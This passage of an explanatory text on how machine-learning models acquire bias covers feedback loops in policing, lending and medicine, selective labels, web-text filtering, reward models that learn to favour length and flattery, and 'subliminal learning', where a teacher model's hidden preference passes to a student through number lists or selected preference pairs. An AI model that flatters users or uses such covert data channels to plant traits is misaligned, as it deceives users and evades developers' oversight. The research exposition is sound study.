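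The trial is better evidence of what officers did with the maps than a simulation is. But it compared the algorithm with analysts, who may have relied on the same kind of records, so both could have sent officers to the wrong places. It also wasn't designed to follow the records through years of retraining. Its results are compatible with Lum and Isaac's, because the urn model predicts a much weaker feedback loop when most records come from victims.

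Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, cites a 2021 investigation which found that PredPol disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods and largely avoided white ones. This is field evidence of where the predictions fell, but it does not establish that a feedback loop caused the pattern, because biased or uneven initial records could produce it in a single round of predictions.

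### Five steps that a decision can alter

Predictive policing is only one example of feedback. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, reviewed 24 papers and distinguished five kinds of feedback loop by which step in the decision-making process a decision alters.

| Loop | What the decision alters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes forward | People with foreign accents give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them |
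| Individual | What a person is really like | Recommended articles change a reader's opinions |
| Feature | The recorded inputs | Repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score |
| Model | Which cases enter the training or test data | A lender sees repayment only from people it lent to |
| Outcome | The result that becomes the label | A high interest rate causes a borrower to default |

The policing example is a model loop, which, like a sampling loop, affects the selection part of a learned bias. An outcome loop affects the label part if Y is defined as what would have happened without the model's influence, such as whether the borrower would have defaulted at an ordinary interest rate. An individual loop can leave both parts at zero, because a model may correctly describe people whom its earlier decisions have changed.

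Several loops can run at once. People may respond strategically, and how they respond determines the type of loop. If a college publishes its admission rule, applicants who study harder in response improve their real qualifications, which is an individual loop. Applicants who only practise for the entrance test may change just their scores, which is a feature loop.

Pagan and colleagues simulated each loop on an online platform with 1,000 users in two groups, where a model decides whom to show a certain video. The loops had very different effects:

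- In the sampling loop, users who were not shown the video left, and newcomers tended to resemble those who stayed. The less interested group shrank from 504 users to 89.
- In the individual loop, users who saw the video grew more interested and the others lost interest, so the gap between the groups widened.
- In the feature loop, the records at first understated one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. New clicks replaced the faulty history, and the error almost disappeared.
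- In the model loop, predictions soon became accurate for the group that saw the video often, but took much longer to improve for the other.
- In the outcome loop, being shown the video made people click more whatever their interest, and a model that started without bias came to misjudge both groups by about 0.2.

The simulation shows that feedback can reduce a bias as well as amplify it. We can't infer from it how common each result is in practice, because Pagan and colleagues chose the starting conditions and the users' reactions.

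### Stable models and best models

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcomes or other data it concerns. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using a model with settings θ. That model is stable if no other model would have a lower average error on D(θ). It is performatively optimal if its average error on D(θ) is no higher than the average error any other model would have on the data resulting from its own use.

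These can be different models. The paper's example is a biased coin, which can stand for a bank that predicts whether borrowers will pay late. Let X = 1 for borrowers who look risky and −1 for the others. The bank predicts a chance of 1/2 + θX and sets interest rates accordingly, which affects borrowers' ability to pay. Suppose the true chance is then

1/2 + 0.2X + 0.25θX

The last term is the effect of the bank's own prediction. The table gives the results for risky-looking borrowers. The results for the other group are a mirror image, with the same average squared error.

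| Model | Predicted chance of paying late | Actual chance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on records from before the model | 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
| Stable | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| Performatively optimal | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

If the bank starts with the first model and keeps retraining, its predictions go from 70% to 75%, then 76.3%, and approach 76.7%. At that point they are exactly right, and retraining no longer changes them. An auditor with records from this period would find the model well calibrated, even though nearly 7 percentage points of the risk come from the bank's own interest rates. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) similarly describes a stable model as one whose resulting data cannot show that it isn't the best model.

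The performatively optimal model is worse for risky-looking borrowers. It overstates their risk by 10 points and makes more of them pay late. This makes their behaviour easier to predict, which lowers the average error. The model is "optimal" only by the bank's measure of error, which doesn't count the harm to borrowers.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining approaches a stable model if the error measure meets certain mathematical conditions and small changes in the model don't change the data too much. Under related conditions, stable and optimal models are close together. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic warn in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) that the two can otherwise be far apart.

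Repeated retraining may also never produce a stable model. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give the example of hospitals that predict which patients will soon return, so that staff can help them avoid it. Suppose 30% of a group of patients return without help, but only 10% do if a nurse calls them, and the hospital arranges calls when the predicted risk is above 20%. A model trained on old records predicts 30%, so the nurses call and 10% return. The retrained model predicts 10%, so the calls stop and 30% return. If the hospital retrains every year on that year's records, the predictions will alternate between 30% and 10% indefinitely. Each new model would be accurate on held-out patients from the year of its training data, but wrong as soon as the hospital used it.

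### Retraining on the people a model accepted

Perdomo and colleagues' theorem assumes that the developer sees everyone's outcome after each round, but with selective labels the developer sees outcomes only for accepted cases. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* that retraining on those cases can go as wrong as the range of possible models allows, even if the model doesn't affect anyone's behaviour.

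Their example can be retold with 1,000 loan applicants, all of whom would repay. For 100 of them x = 1, and for the other 900 x = −1. The lender's model estimates the chance of repayment as

1 / (1 + e^(−θx))

where θ can be anything from 0 to 5. The lender accepts anyone with an estimate of at least 50%. If θ starts above 0, the lender accepts only the 100 applicants with x = 1, and they all repay. To fit their records better, retraining raises θ to its maximum of 5. The model now gives those applicants a 99.3% chance of repaying and the other 900 a 0.7% chance. Held-out borrowers would confirm the first figure, and nothing in the repayment records would contradict the second. If the lender had everyone's outcome, it would set θ to 0 and accept all 1,000.

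This result depends partly on the model's simple form, which can raise one group's estimate only by lowering the other's. A more flexible model would not have to rate the 900 so low. But it would still have no repayment records for them, so its estimate would depend on its starting assumptions.

Valdrighi and colleagues also simulated 400 rounds of lending in which decisions changed people's credit scores. Training only on accepted applicants produced a model further from the stable one than their method did. Adding data from earlier rounds made almost no difference. Their method assigns each rejected applicant a range of possible repayment rates and trains the model against the worst case in that range. To narrow the range, they assume a limit on how much repayment can differ between similar applicants. A lender that applies a strict cut-off cannot establish that limit from records of accepted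 applicants alone. In one version of the experiment, they estimated it by accepting a few applicants at random.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that if a lender checks equal opportunity only among the people it accepted, every group's true positive rate is 100% by definition. The measured gap between groups is therefore always zero, and a program that tries to reduce it has nothing to correct.

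In their lending simulation, a borrower's credit score rose after repayment and fell after default. A program that only maximised profit had an average true gap of 0.38. Three programs that were also designed to satisfy the fairness rule, using data on accepted applicants, had gaps of 0.30, 0.37 and 0.41. The researchers' program estimated the missing outcomes and accepted some applicants of every kind, which reduced the gap to 0.03. It also reduced the lender's final funds from about 1,625 units to 1,246. In a simulation of school admissions, none of the programs reached the target gap of 0.05, including one that had access to all the outcomes.

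### A harmful model that still tests well

In medicine, feedback can make a harmful model look better. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with late-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for those likely to live longest. A model trained on its records correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. The hospital therefore withdraws radiotherapy from these patients, who benefited most from it because fast-growing tumours respond better to the treatment.

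Suppose there are 500 patients of each kind, and radiotherapy doubles six-month survival for those with fast-growing tumours but does nothing for the others.

| | Slow-growing: alive after six months | Fast-growing: alive after six months | Model's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | 300 of 500 | 200 of 500 | 0.60 |
| Treatment follows the model | 300 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 0.71 |

A hundred more people die within six months, and the model's AUC rises because the two groups' survival now differs more. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model was working better.

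A beneficial model can look worse for the same reason. If doctors give preventive drugs to people at high risk of a heart attack, fewer of those people have one, and the model separates high-risk from low-risk patients less well. Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out what a change in AUC means in a simple setting, where the model uses one yes-or-no feature, doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same.

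| Who gets treatment under the model | Who got it before | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the best outlook | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with the best outlook | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at highest risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at highest risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

These are mathematical results. The researchers also ran the calculations for a range of treatment effects and found that harmful models could gain more than 0.1 in AUC without extreme assumptions. They did not measure how often this happens in hospitals.

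The problem in the radiotherapy example would show up in a calibration check, which compares predicted rates with actual ones. The model predicts that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours will survive six months, but only 20% do. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that, in their setting, a model can be well calibrated both before and after its introduction only if it changed no one's treatment or changed it only where treatment made no difference, so a model that stays well calibrated is useless for choosing treatments.

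But retraining would remove this warning sign. A model trained on the new records would predict 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, the hospital would keep withholding radiotherapy, and 20% would survive. To someone who saw only the new records, the model would look accurate and these patients would seem to have a poor outlook.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar hypothetical case involving ECMO, a machine that does the work of the lungs. If a hospital refuses ECMO to patients with a predicted survival below 10%, it won't find out when better equipment would have saved them. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* adds that a prediction can prevent learning even if it doesn't change the outcome, as when doctors withdraw life support from a patient who would have died anyway.

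*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. This could help if doctors sometimes continued treatment despite a prediction of a poor outcome, and if the records show when they did.

A trial offers more direct evidence. In their preprint, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2023) recommend giving the model to randomly chosen clinicians and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians' patients. They criticise guidance from American and European medicines regulators because the monitoring it describes focuses mainly on predictive performance.

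### When feedback corrects an error

Feedback tends to correct a model when its mistakes lead to informative new data. Suppose 80% of the applicants in each of two groups would repay a loan, and a bank lends to a group if its predicted repayment rate is at least 70%. Faulty old records lead the bank to predict 90% for group a and 60% for group b. The bank lends to group a, sees that 80% repay and corrects its overestimate. It never lends to group b, so it gets no repayment data that could correct its underestimate.

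Some random variation in a model's decisions can help correct its errors. In Pagan and colleagues' model loop, predictions for the neglected group eventually improved because noise in the data occasionally led the platform to show the video to members of that group. Data that don't depend on the model's decisions can also correct it, as accurate crime reports did in the urn model. The feature loop corrected the records because the new clicks measured users' interest accurately. If the clicks had also depended on how prominently the platform displayed the video, the loop could have replaced one error with another.

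### What a series of snapshots can reveal

A feedback loop changes data over time, so a single snapshot of a dataset can't show one. Several snapshots may show signs of a loop, but something other than the model could also explain each sign.

| Loop | Possible sign in a series of snapshots | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | One group's share of the users falls | The group moved to a competitor |
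| Individual | Two groups' interests grow apart | Outside events changed people's views |
| Feature | The same input value begins to go with different outcomes | Clerks changed how they record the input |
| Model | Labelled cases cover a narrower range of inputs | Different kinds of people applied |
| Outcome | Outcome rates change when the model comes into use | The economy changed at the same time |

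Knowing when the model came into use helps to decide between these explanations, especially if branches adopted it at different times. But timing isn't always reliable. Fybish and Susnjak note that the effects of a loop may become visible only after a model has been in use for a while.

Comparing records from year to year can't reveal a feedback loop that has already settled. In the opening example, the counts for the two districts are 600 and 400 every year. They would be the same if the first district really had 60% of the crime and the police divided their patrols equally. The bank with the stable model would also see the same rate of late payment every year. To detect the loop in either case, an auditor would need records from before it settled or information about the decisions, such as patrol logs or interest rates.

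Few researchers test whether a method for reducing bias still works after several rounds of retraining. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, cite a survey in which 115 of 127 studies tested their methods on fixed data without updating the model. They screened 347 papers themselves and found only 24 that tested a method over repeated updates, in simulations or with live users. Of these, 13 measured only performance, such as how often people clicked, and not fairness. The tests with live users also mostly measured performance.

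## Biases that language models acquire from selected, rated and generated text

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, mostly from the web. In post-training, developers adjust it with example conversations and people's ratings of its answers. They also use text that other models wrote. All three mechanisms apply here: filters select which web pages enter the data, ratings are a proxy label for quality, and training on model-written text can create a feedback loop.

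### What filters remove

Raw web text contains a lot of spam, code, boilerplate and pornography, so developers filter it. The crudest filter is a blocklist. The developers of C4, a widely used collection of web text, removed any page containing a word from a list of "bad" words originally compiled to keep obscenities out of a search engine's suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) compared C4 with a version made without the list. The list had removed 42% of the pages that a classifier labeled as African American English, but only 6.2% of those it labeled as white-aligned English.

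Suppose a crawl contains 100 pages in African American English and 900 other pages. If a blocklist filter leaves 58 of the first group and 844 of the second, the share in African American English falls from 10% to 6.4%. An auditor who has only the remaining 902 pages can count the 58, but can't tell whether a filter removed others or nobody wrote them. The remaining pages are also unrepresentative, because none of them contains a blocked word. *Data Caricatures* (2025) found that open pretraining collections often both underrepresent and misrepresent African American Language.

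Newer filters score each page for quality, often by its similarity to reference texts such as Wikipedia and books. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) found that one such filter favoured writers from cities and from places with better education and more expensive homes. Finding this required knowing where the writers came from, which is rarely clear from the text. *AboutMe* (2024) tested ten filters using website owners' descriptions of themselves.

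Even without a filter, the web is a selected sample of what people think. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) matched web text to a database of state-controlled news outlets and found that state media's share of the web data was highest in Uyghur, at 17.8%. A list of web addresses would not have shown which outlets a government controls.

It is harder to predict what filtering does to a model's biases. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, compared 25 models that differed only in their pretraining data. They used two tests made of paired sentences, such as one calling Italians lazy and one calling them diligent. A model's score is based on how often it favours the stereotyped version, and 50% is neutral. Keeping only the top tenth of pages by a quality score had these effects:

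| Collection | Change on CrowS-Pairs | Change on StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon plus Common Crawl | +3.70 points | +2.00 points |
| DCLM-Baseline | −1.85 points | +1.00 point |

Some of these changes may be due to chance. When Yahia and colleagues compared ten smaller models trained on the same data with different random seeds, the scores had standard deviations of 1.21 points on CrowS-Pairs and 0.84 on StereoSet. Removing text from the discussion site Reddit moved gender scores closer to neutral on both tests, but it moved race scores in opposite directions on the two tests. So knowing that a filter removed one group's writing isn't enough to predict which stereotypes the model will learn more strongly.

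### Ratings as labels for quality

In a common form of post-training, developers show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They train a reward model to predict these choices, then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The rater's choice is the label, L, and the answer's real quality is Y.

Reward models usually assume that the chance of a rater preferring answer 1 to answer 2 is

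P(1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

where r₁ and r₂ are the two answers' rewards. Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. The reward model then learns to give the longer answer an extra ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41.

A language model trained only to maximise reward would always choose the longer answer. Developers normally add a penalty for moving away from the original model, which makes the new probability of each answer proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and a smaller β means a weaker penalty. If the original model wrote long and short answers equally often and β is 0.1, the trained model will write the long one 98% of the time, even though raters only mildly preferred it. As with other proxy labels, a test on held-out ratings would not reveal the problem.

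*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites research in which this kind of training greatly amplified a slight preference for longer answers in the ratings. It also cites a finding that whether an answer matches the user's beliefs is among the best predictors of whether people prefer it, so training on those preferences would teach a model to flatter.

But a preference for length is not necessarily a mistake. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often want detail, and detailed answers are longer. In one study cited in *Reward Bias Substitution*, two methods of removing the link between length and reward made the reward model less accurate overall and more than doubled its failures on questions where people favoured the longer answer. Removing one bias can also shift a model towards others. *Reward Bias Substitution* names flattery and a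 confident tone as the most likely substitutes for length.

Some errors in reward models are easier to find because they exceed any bias in the raters' judgements. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) experimentally isolated five features: length, list-like structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Across all five, the model disagreed with most human raters in 39.4% of evaluations. An auditor with enough human ratings can detect such conflicts. But if the raters also reward flattery, collecting more ratings of the same kind won't reveal the bias.

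The evidence that raters favour flattery is weaker than it first appeared. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined three well-known collections of ratings, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied between collections. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. For example, agreeing with a user who says that Canberra is the capital of Australia is not flattery. If a row records only the two answers and the rater's choice, an auditor has to judge whether the user was right.

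### Several rounds of model-written text

Text from today's models can become training data for later ones. Whether this strengthens a bias depends partly on how the models generate text. Suppose 60% of the nurses in a collection of stories are women. If a model trained on the stories reproduces that share on average, and the next model learns from its output, the expected share stays at 60%, although chance variation accumulates with each round.

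Developers often make models favour more likely words, however, to produce more coherent text. A common setting, a temperature of 0.8, raises the odds of the more likely of two options to the power 1.25. If this setting applies to the nurse's sex in every round, the share of women rises from 60% to 62% after one round, 78% after five and 98% after ten. If half of each round's training text is the original human writing, the share settles at about 63%. As with other feedback loops, someone who saw only the fifth collection could not tell that the share had started at 60%.

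*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same tendency to over-represent the majority, and asserts that each round of training on synthetic text compounds the last. That is a prediction from how models generate text, and the survey does not test it. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), an experimental study, reports bias amplification in models trained on synthetic biographies. It started with a balanced set of 27,752 human-written biographies and compared two kinds of loop:

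- In one, each round trained a fresh copy of the base model on the previous model's biographies, so a bias could pass from round to round only through the text.
- In the other, the same model continued to train on its own biographies, so a bias could also persist in the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that training changes.

Experiments like this can show that a loop is able to strengthen a bias, but not how much it has done so in deployed models. Developers of those models combine model-written text with human text, filter both, and change other parts of the training at the same time. If a company's new model is more biased than its last one, outsiders can't attribute the difference to synthetic text without knowing what went into each model.

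### When the training text does predict a model's leanings

Studies of political opinion provide the best evidence that training text can be a good guide to what a model will learn, in contrast to the findings so far. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, examined the OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia model families, whose training data are public. They sampled about 145,000 to 474,000 documents from each collection and used other language models to classify them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

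They then measured the models' own positions using 239 statements, such as a call for free childcare, from voting-advice websites in seven European countries. The statements cover eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and the environment. They asked the models about each statement in 72 ways and sampled 30 answers each time. They also scored the documents on each issue by subtracting the number against from the number in favour and dividing by the sum of the two. The last column below shows the correlation between the documents' positions and the model's.

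| Training data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio | Correlation with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 | 0.92 |
| OLMo 3, late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 | 0.91 |
| OLMo 3, example conversations | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 | 0.96 |
| OLMo 3, preference data | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 | 0.93 |
| Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 | 0.88 |
| Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 | 0.66 (not significant) |

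Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection. In validation tests, the classifier missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger. The models mostly leaned the same way as their data, and OLMo 3 already leaned that way before post-training.

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar result with 32 US Supreme Court cases. The study compared models' opinions on each case with documents about it in open collections and with surveys of at least 1,500 Americans. The opinions of two versions of an earlier OLMo correlated with their own pretraining data (0.57 and 0.63), but not significantly with public opinion.

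Yahia and colleagues found a similar link for stereotypes. When a group and a stereotyped word appeared together in the training text more often than expected by chance, models tended to favour the stereotyped sentence. The correlation was absent before training and appeared within the first few thousand steps, as the models were learning basic language. It mostly persisted after post-training.

These correlations call for some caution because each of Ceron and colleagues' figures is based on only eight policy issues. The four pretraining collections also have an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, so a model might correlate well with a collection it was not trained on. In fact, Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o, whose training data are secret, matched three open collections significantly better than it matched the surveyed groups.

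Correlation also does not measure the overall level of support. If documents score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 on three issues and a model scores 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the correlation is 1, although the model is more favourable on every issue. Ceron and colleagues say that their results do not show that changing the data would change the model proportionally. A causal link is still plausible, because earlier experiments found that further training on left- or right-leaning text shifts a model's answers.

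Someone auditing a dataset can estimate from its text what pattern a model will learn, but not how the text differs from the views or circumstances of people outside it. Xu and colleagues needed surveys to make that comparison, and *Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024) needed disease statistics to show that web text mentioned Hispanic people alongside tuberculosis far less often than actual cases would suggest. GPT-4 estimated their share of cases to be higher than their share of mentions in the text, so the model had not simply copied how often the words appeared together.

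There are other exceptions. The multilingual model BLOOMZ showed no significant correlation with the collections Xu and colleagues tested, possibly because it had also learned from other languages. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) compared a medical model's word predictions with word frequencies in clinical text. In seven of twelve comparisons, the model's associations were the opposite of those in the text. For example, the word "refused" was more common in text about Black patients, but the model rated it less likely for them.

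Two models can learn different biases from the same text. Yahia and colleagues tested ten random seeds and found that the score for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.44 points, while the score for the whole benchmark varied by 3.94 points. Part of the larger spread is probably noise, since a single category contains fewer sentences than the whole benchmark.

### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

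The clearest case of a bias that depends on the learner is subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and published in *Nature* in 2026. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discard any reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
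3. They train a "student" model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often says cats. According to Cloud and colleagues' theory, this happens because teacher and student started from the same model.

A toy model with two weights, u and v, shows why that matters. Suppose a higher u makes a model more likely to name cats, and the teacher's tendency to write the number 7 is 0.6u + 0.8v. Making the teacher favour cats raises u by 1, which raises its tendency to write 7s by 0.6. Training then raises the student's tendency to write 7s by the same amount. The usual training method changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the output, so what the student learns depends on how its weights affect the numbers it writes.

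| Student's tendency to write 7s | Change in u | Change in v |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6u + 0.8v, as in the teacher | +0.36 | +0.48 |
| v | 0 | +0.60 |
| −0.6u + 0.8v | −0.36 | +0.48 |

All three students match the teacher's numbers equally well, but the first becomes more likely to name cats, the second doesn't change and the third becomes less likely to. A student built like the teacher always moves in the teacher's direction, because the calculation multiplies the link between numbers and cats by itself (0.6 × 0.6). If favouring cats had made the teacher write fewer 7s, the link would have been negative, but the product would still have been positive.

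### How much the starting model matters

In real models, the evidence on transfer between model families is mixed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two student models on the same million number lists, generated by a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. The Llama student named cats in only a few percent of its answers, but before training it had not named them in any of 1,000 answers.

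In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied what teacher and student had in common. They trained many students and counted those that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did. The control students were trained on numbers from an unbiased model. For the students they counted, the last column gives the median rise in the chance of naming the animal, compared with a matched control.

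| Small Pythia models | Students above every control | Median rise |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Each condition produced more such students than chance would, so a shared starting point is not necessary. It mattered a great deal for number lists, but less when the student wrote ordinary text and learned from the probabilities the teacher assigned to every possible next word. That setting gives the student much more information, and pairs of the same model had no consistent advantage in it.

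Researchers also disagree about how fragile the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they retrained all of a model's weights instead of a small add-on. It also depended on context. One student named wolves in 50% of its answers when the test used the same opening instruction as its training, but in 13% without it. Lawrence Feng replied in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* (2026) that retraining all the weights does produce the effect with a better-chosen learning rate and far more data, up to a million examples. Tang and colleagues also produced it by retraining all the weights of a small model. The effect therefore does not seem to be merely a by-product of the add-on method, but its sensitivity to context may still limit how often it matters in practice.

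### Whether this is selection, measurement error or neither

Tang and colleagues made artificial lists that preserved only how often the teacher put each number first. These lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. An auditor who counted the teacher's numbers might therefore notice that some are too common, but could not tell from the count that this makes a particular model favour bears.

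The error that matters appears in the student's answers about animals, for which the dataset has no labels. Every number in the dataset is recorded correctly, and a student can reproduce the lists perfectly. The effect can still be described as measurement error if the lists are meant to be random, because a teacher that prefers cats is a faulty source of random numbers.

There is a better case for selection. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, produced similar effects without asking a teacher to write anything. They took ordinary pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and scored each pair by how much an instruction, such as one to reply in Spanish, increased a model's preference for the chosen answer:

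score = [log P(chosen | instruction) − log P(rejected | instruction)] − [log P(chosen) − log P(rejected)]

All the probabilities are also conditional on the user's question. Models trained on the highest-scoring pairs replied in Spanish, although the dataset contained no Spanish. Each pair was only slightly connected with this behaviour, but the effects of many pairs add up when they push the model the same way. If 1,000 pairs each push a model by 0.01 in a random direction, their total is usually within about 0.6 of zero. Keeping only the 500 or so that push in the same direction gives a total of about 5.

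Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, report a preliminary experiment without a teacher model. They trained a small Llama model on truly random numbers, but left out of the training signal the 27% of numbers that they calculated would do most to discourage it from naming elephants. The share of answers naming elephants rose from 17% before training to 80%. Selection alone caused this change, since including every number prevented it and leaving out a random 27% had almost no effect.

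This still differs from the selection at a hospital or bank. Any sufficiently flexible model would learn the same false pattern from the hospital's 190 patients, whereas Long and Paulo found that the numbers that mattered varied between models, and even between versions of one model trained with different seeds. Aden-Ali and colleagues' selected pairs worked across different kinds of model, so the effect's dependence on the model is a matter of degree.

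The formula for learned bias can be extended to cover it. If q(x) is the model's actual prediction, the full gap has a third part:

**Learner part:** q(x) − P(L=1 | x, S=1)

This is zero for a model that has fitted plentiful data perfectly, so it could be ignored earlier. In the number experiments, x is a question about animals and the dataset has no rows with that input, so P(L=1 | x, S=1) is undefined and the gap can't be divided into parts. The model's answer has to come from its earlier training and from how its weights connect one task to another. The lender with no repayment records for 900 of its applicants had a simpler version of this problem.

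On this view, selection can produce subliminal learning from numbers generated by a teacher model, but the effect is neither measurement error nor ordinary selection bias. Lecture notes from MIT suggest that such data amplify tendencies the student already had instead of giving it new information. Whether a favourite animal is a bias is also debatable, since there is no true answer to depart from. Tang and colleagues tested only preferences for animals, trees and colours, so their results do not show that social prejudices spread between models in the same way.

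Some of these effects can be found before anyone deploys a model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) searched for an instruction that would explain a dataset's hidden influence, and recovered instructions reflecting the trait from preference pairs selected by Aden-Ali and colleagues' method. The search needs a language model as well as the dataset. For number lists, the choice of model would matter too. An auditor who trained a Llama model on the million lists from Qwen would have seen a small rise in answers naming cats, and could have badly underestimated the effect on a developer's Qwen model.

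## Evidence and bounds from outside the dataset

An auditor who can't tell from a dataset whether a model has learned a bias can look for evidence elsewhere. For the two towns with the same police records, searching a hundred people at random would have been enough. Other sources include differences between decision-makers, more careful measurements, randomised trials and records from several places. Each helps with particular kinds of bias and requires its own assumptions. If none is available, the auditor can at least calculate how large the error could be.

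### Tax audits chosen at random

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) learns whether a tax return is wrong only by auditing it, so its records have selective labels. Its ordinary programmes audited 780,627 of about 148 million returns for 2014. It also runs a research programme that picks returns at random and examines them almost line by line. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) used 71,878 of these random audits to study racial disparities in ordinary audits.

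"Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits" estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Most of the gap arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to workers on low and middle incomes. By the lower estimate, the IRS audited 3.00% of Black claimants and 1.04% of other claimants.

One possible explanation is that Black claimants underreported more tax. The ordinary audits can't test this alone, because the IRS chose those returns for a reason. The researchers therefore combined the two kinds of audit using Bayes' rule:

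P(audited | amount, group) = P(amount | audited, group) × P(audited | group) / P(amount | group)

Here "amount" is how much tax a person underreported, and the denominator comes from random audits. Suppose the IRS audits 2% of a group and finds that 30% of those audited underreported by more than $5,000. If random audits show that 10% of the whole group did so, the audit rate among people who underreported by that much is 0.3 × 0.02 / 0.1, or 6%. Elzayn and colleagues found that Black claimants had a higher audit rate than other claimants at every level of underreporting.

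They then treated the randomly audited claimants as a complete population and simulated different rules for choosing 1.45% of them to audit, the IRS's actual audit rate for claimants.

| Rule for choosing whom to audit | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Most underreported tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Most underreported tax, as predicted by a model | 0.45% | 1.71% |
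| Most overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Most overclaimed credits, as predicted by a model | 2.84% | 1.09% |

The direction of the disparity depends on whether the label is unpaid tax or overclaimed credits. The largest sums of unpaid tax came mainly from people who hid so much business income that they appeared to qualify for the credit, and these people were disproportionately not Black. Black claimants more often made mistakes about which children they could claim, and these mistakes lead to large overclaims of credits. One likely reason is that the rules can stop people from claiming the child of a partner they live with but have not married.

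If the aim is to recover unpaid tax, overclaimed credits are a proxy label. The researchers could not publish how the IRS selects returns, but according to government documents, its main programme for auditing claimants looks for people who don't qualify for credits. The last row of the table is also close to the actual rates. Changing the label would make auditing more expensive, because audits of business income cost more, but it would also find more unpaid tax.

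Random selection removes selection bias among people who file returns, but it doesn't correct auditors' mistakes. Even a line-by-line audit can miss unpaid tax, and missing more of it in one group than in another would distort the comparison. Elzayn and colleagues think this matters little here, because the known inaccuracies are concentrated among people with the highest incomes.

### Judges of differing leniency

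Few courts would release defendants at random to see what they do, but the assignment of judges can make release depend partly on chance. In New York City, which judge hears a bail case depends largely on when and where police made the arrest, and some judges release many more people than others. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) used 595,186 cases heard by 268 judges to measure discrimination by an algorithm that recommends whom to release.

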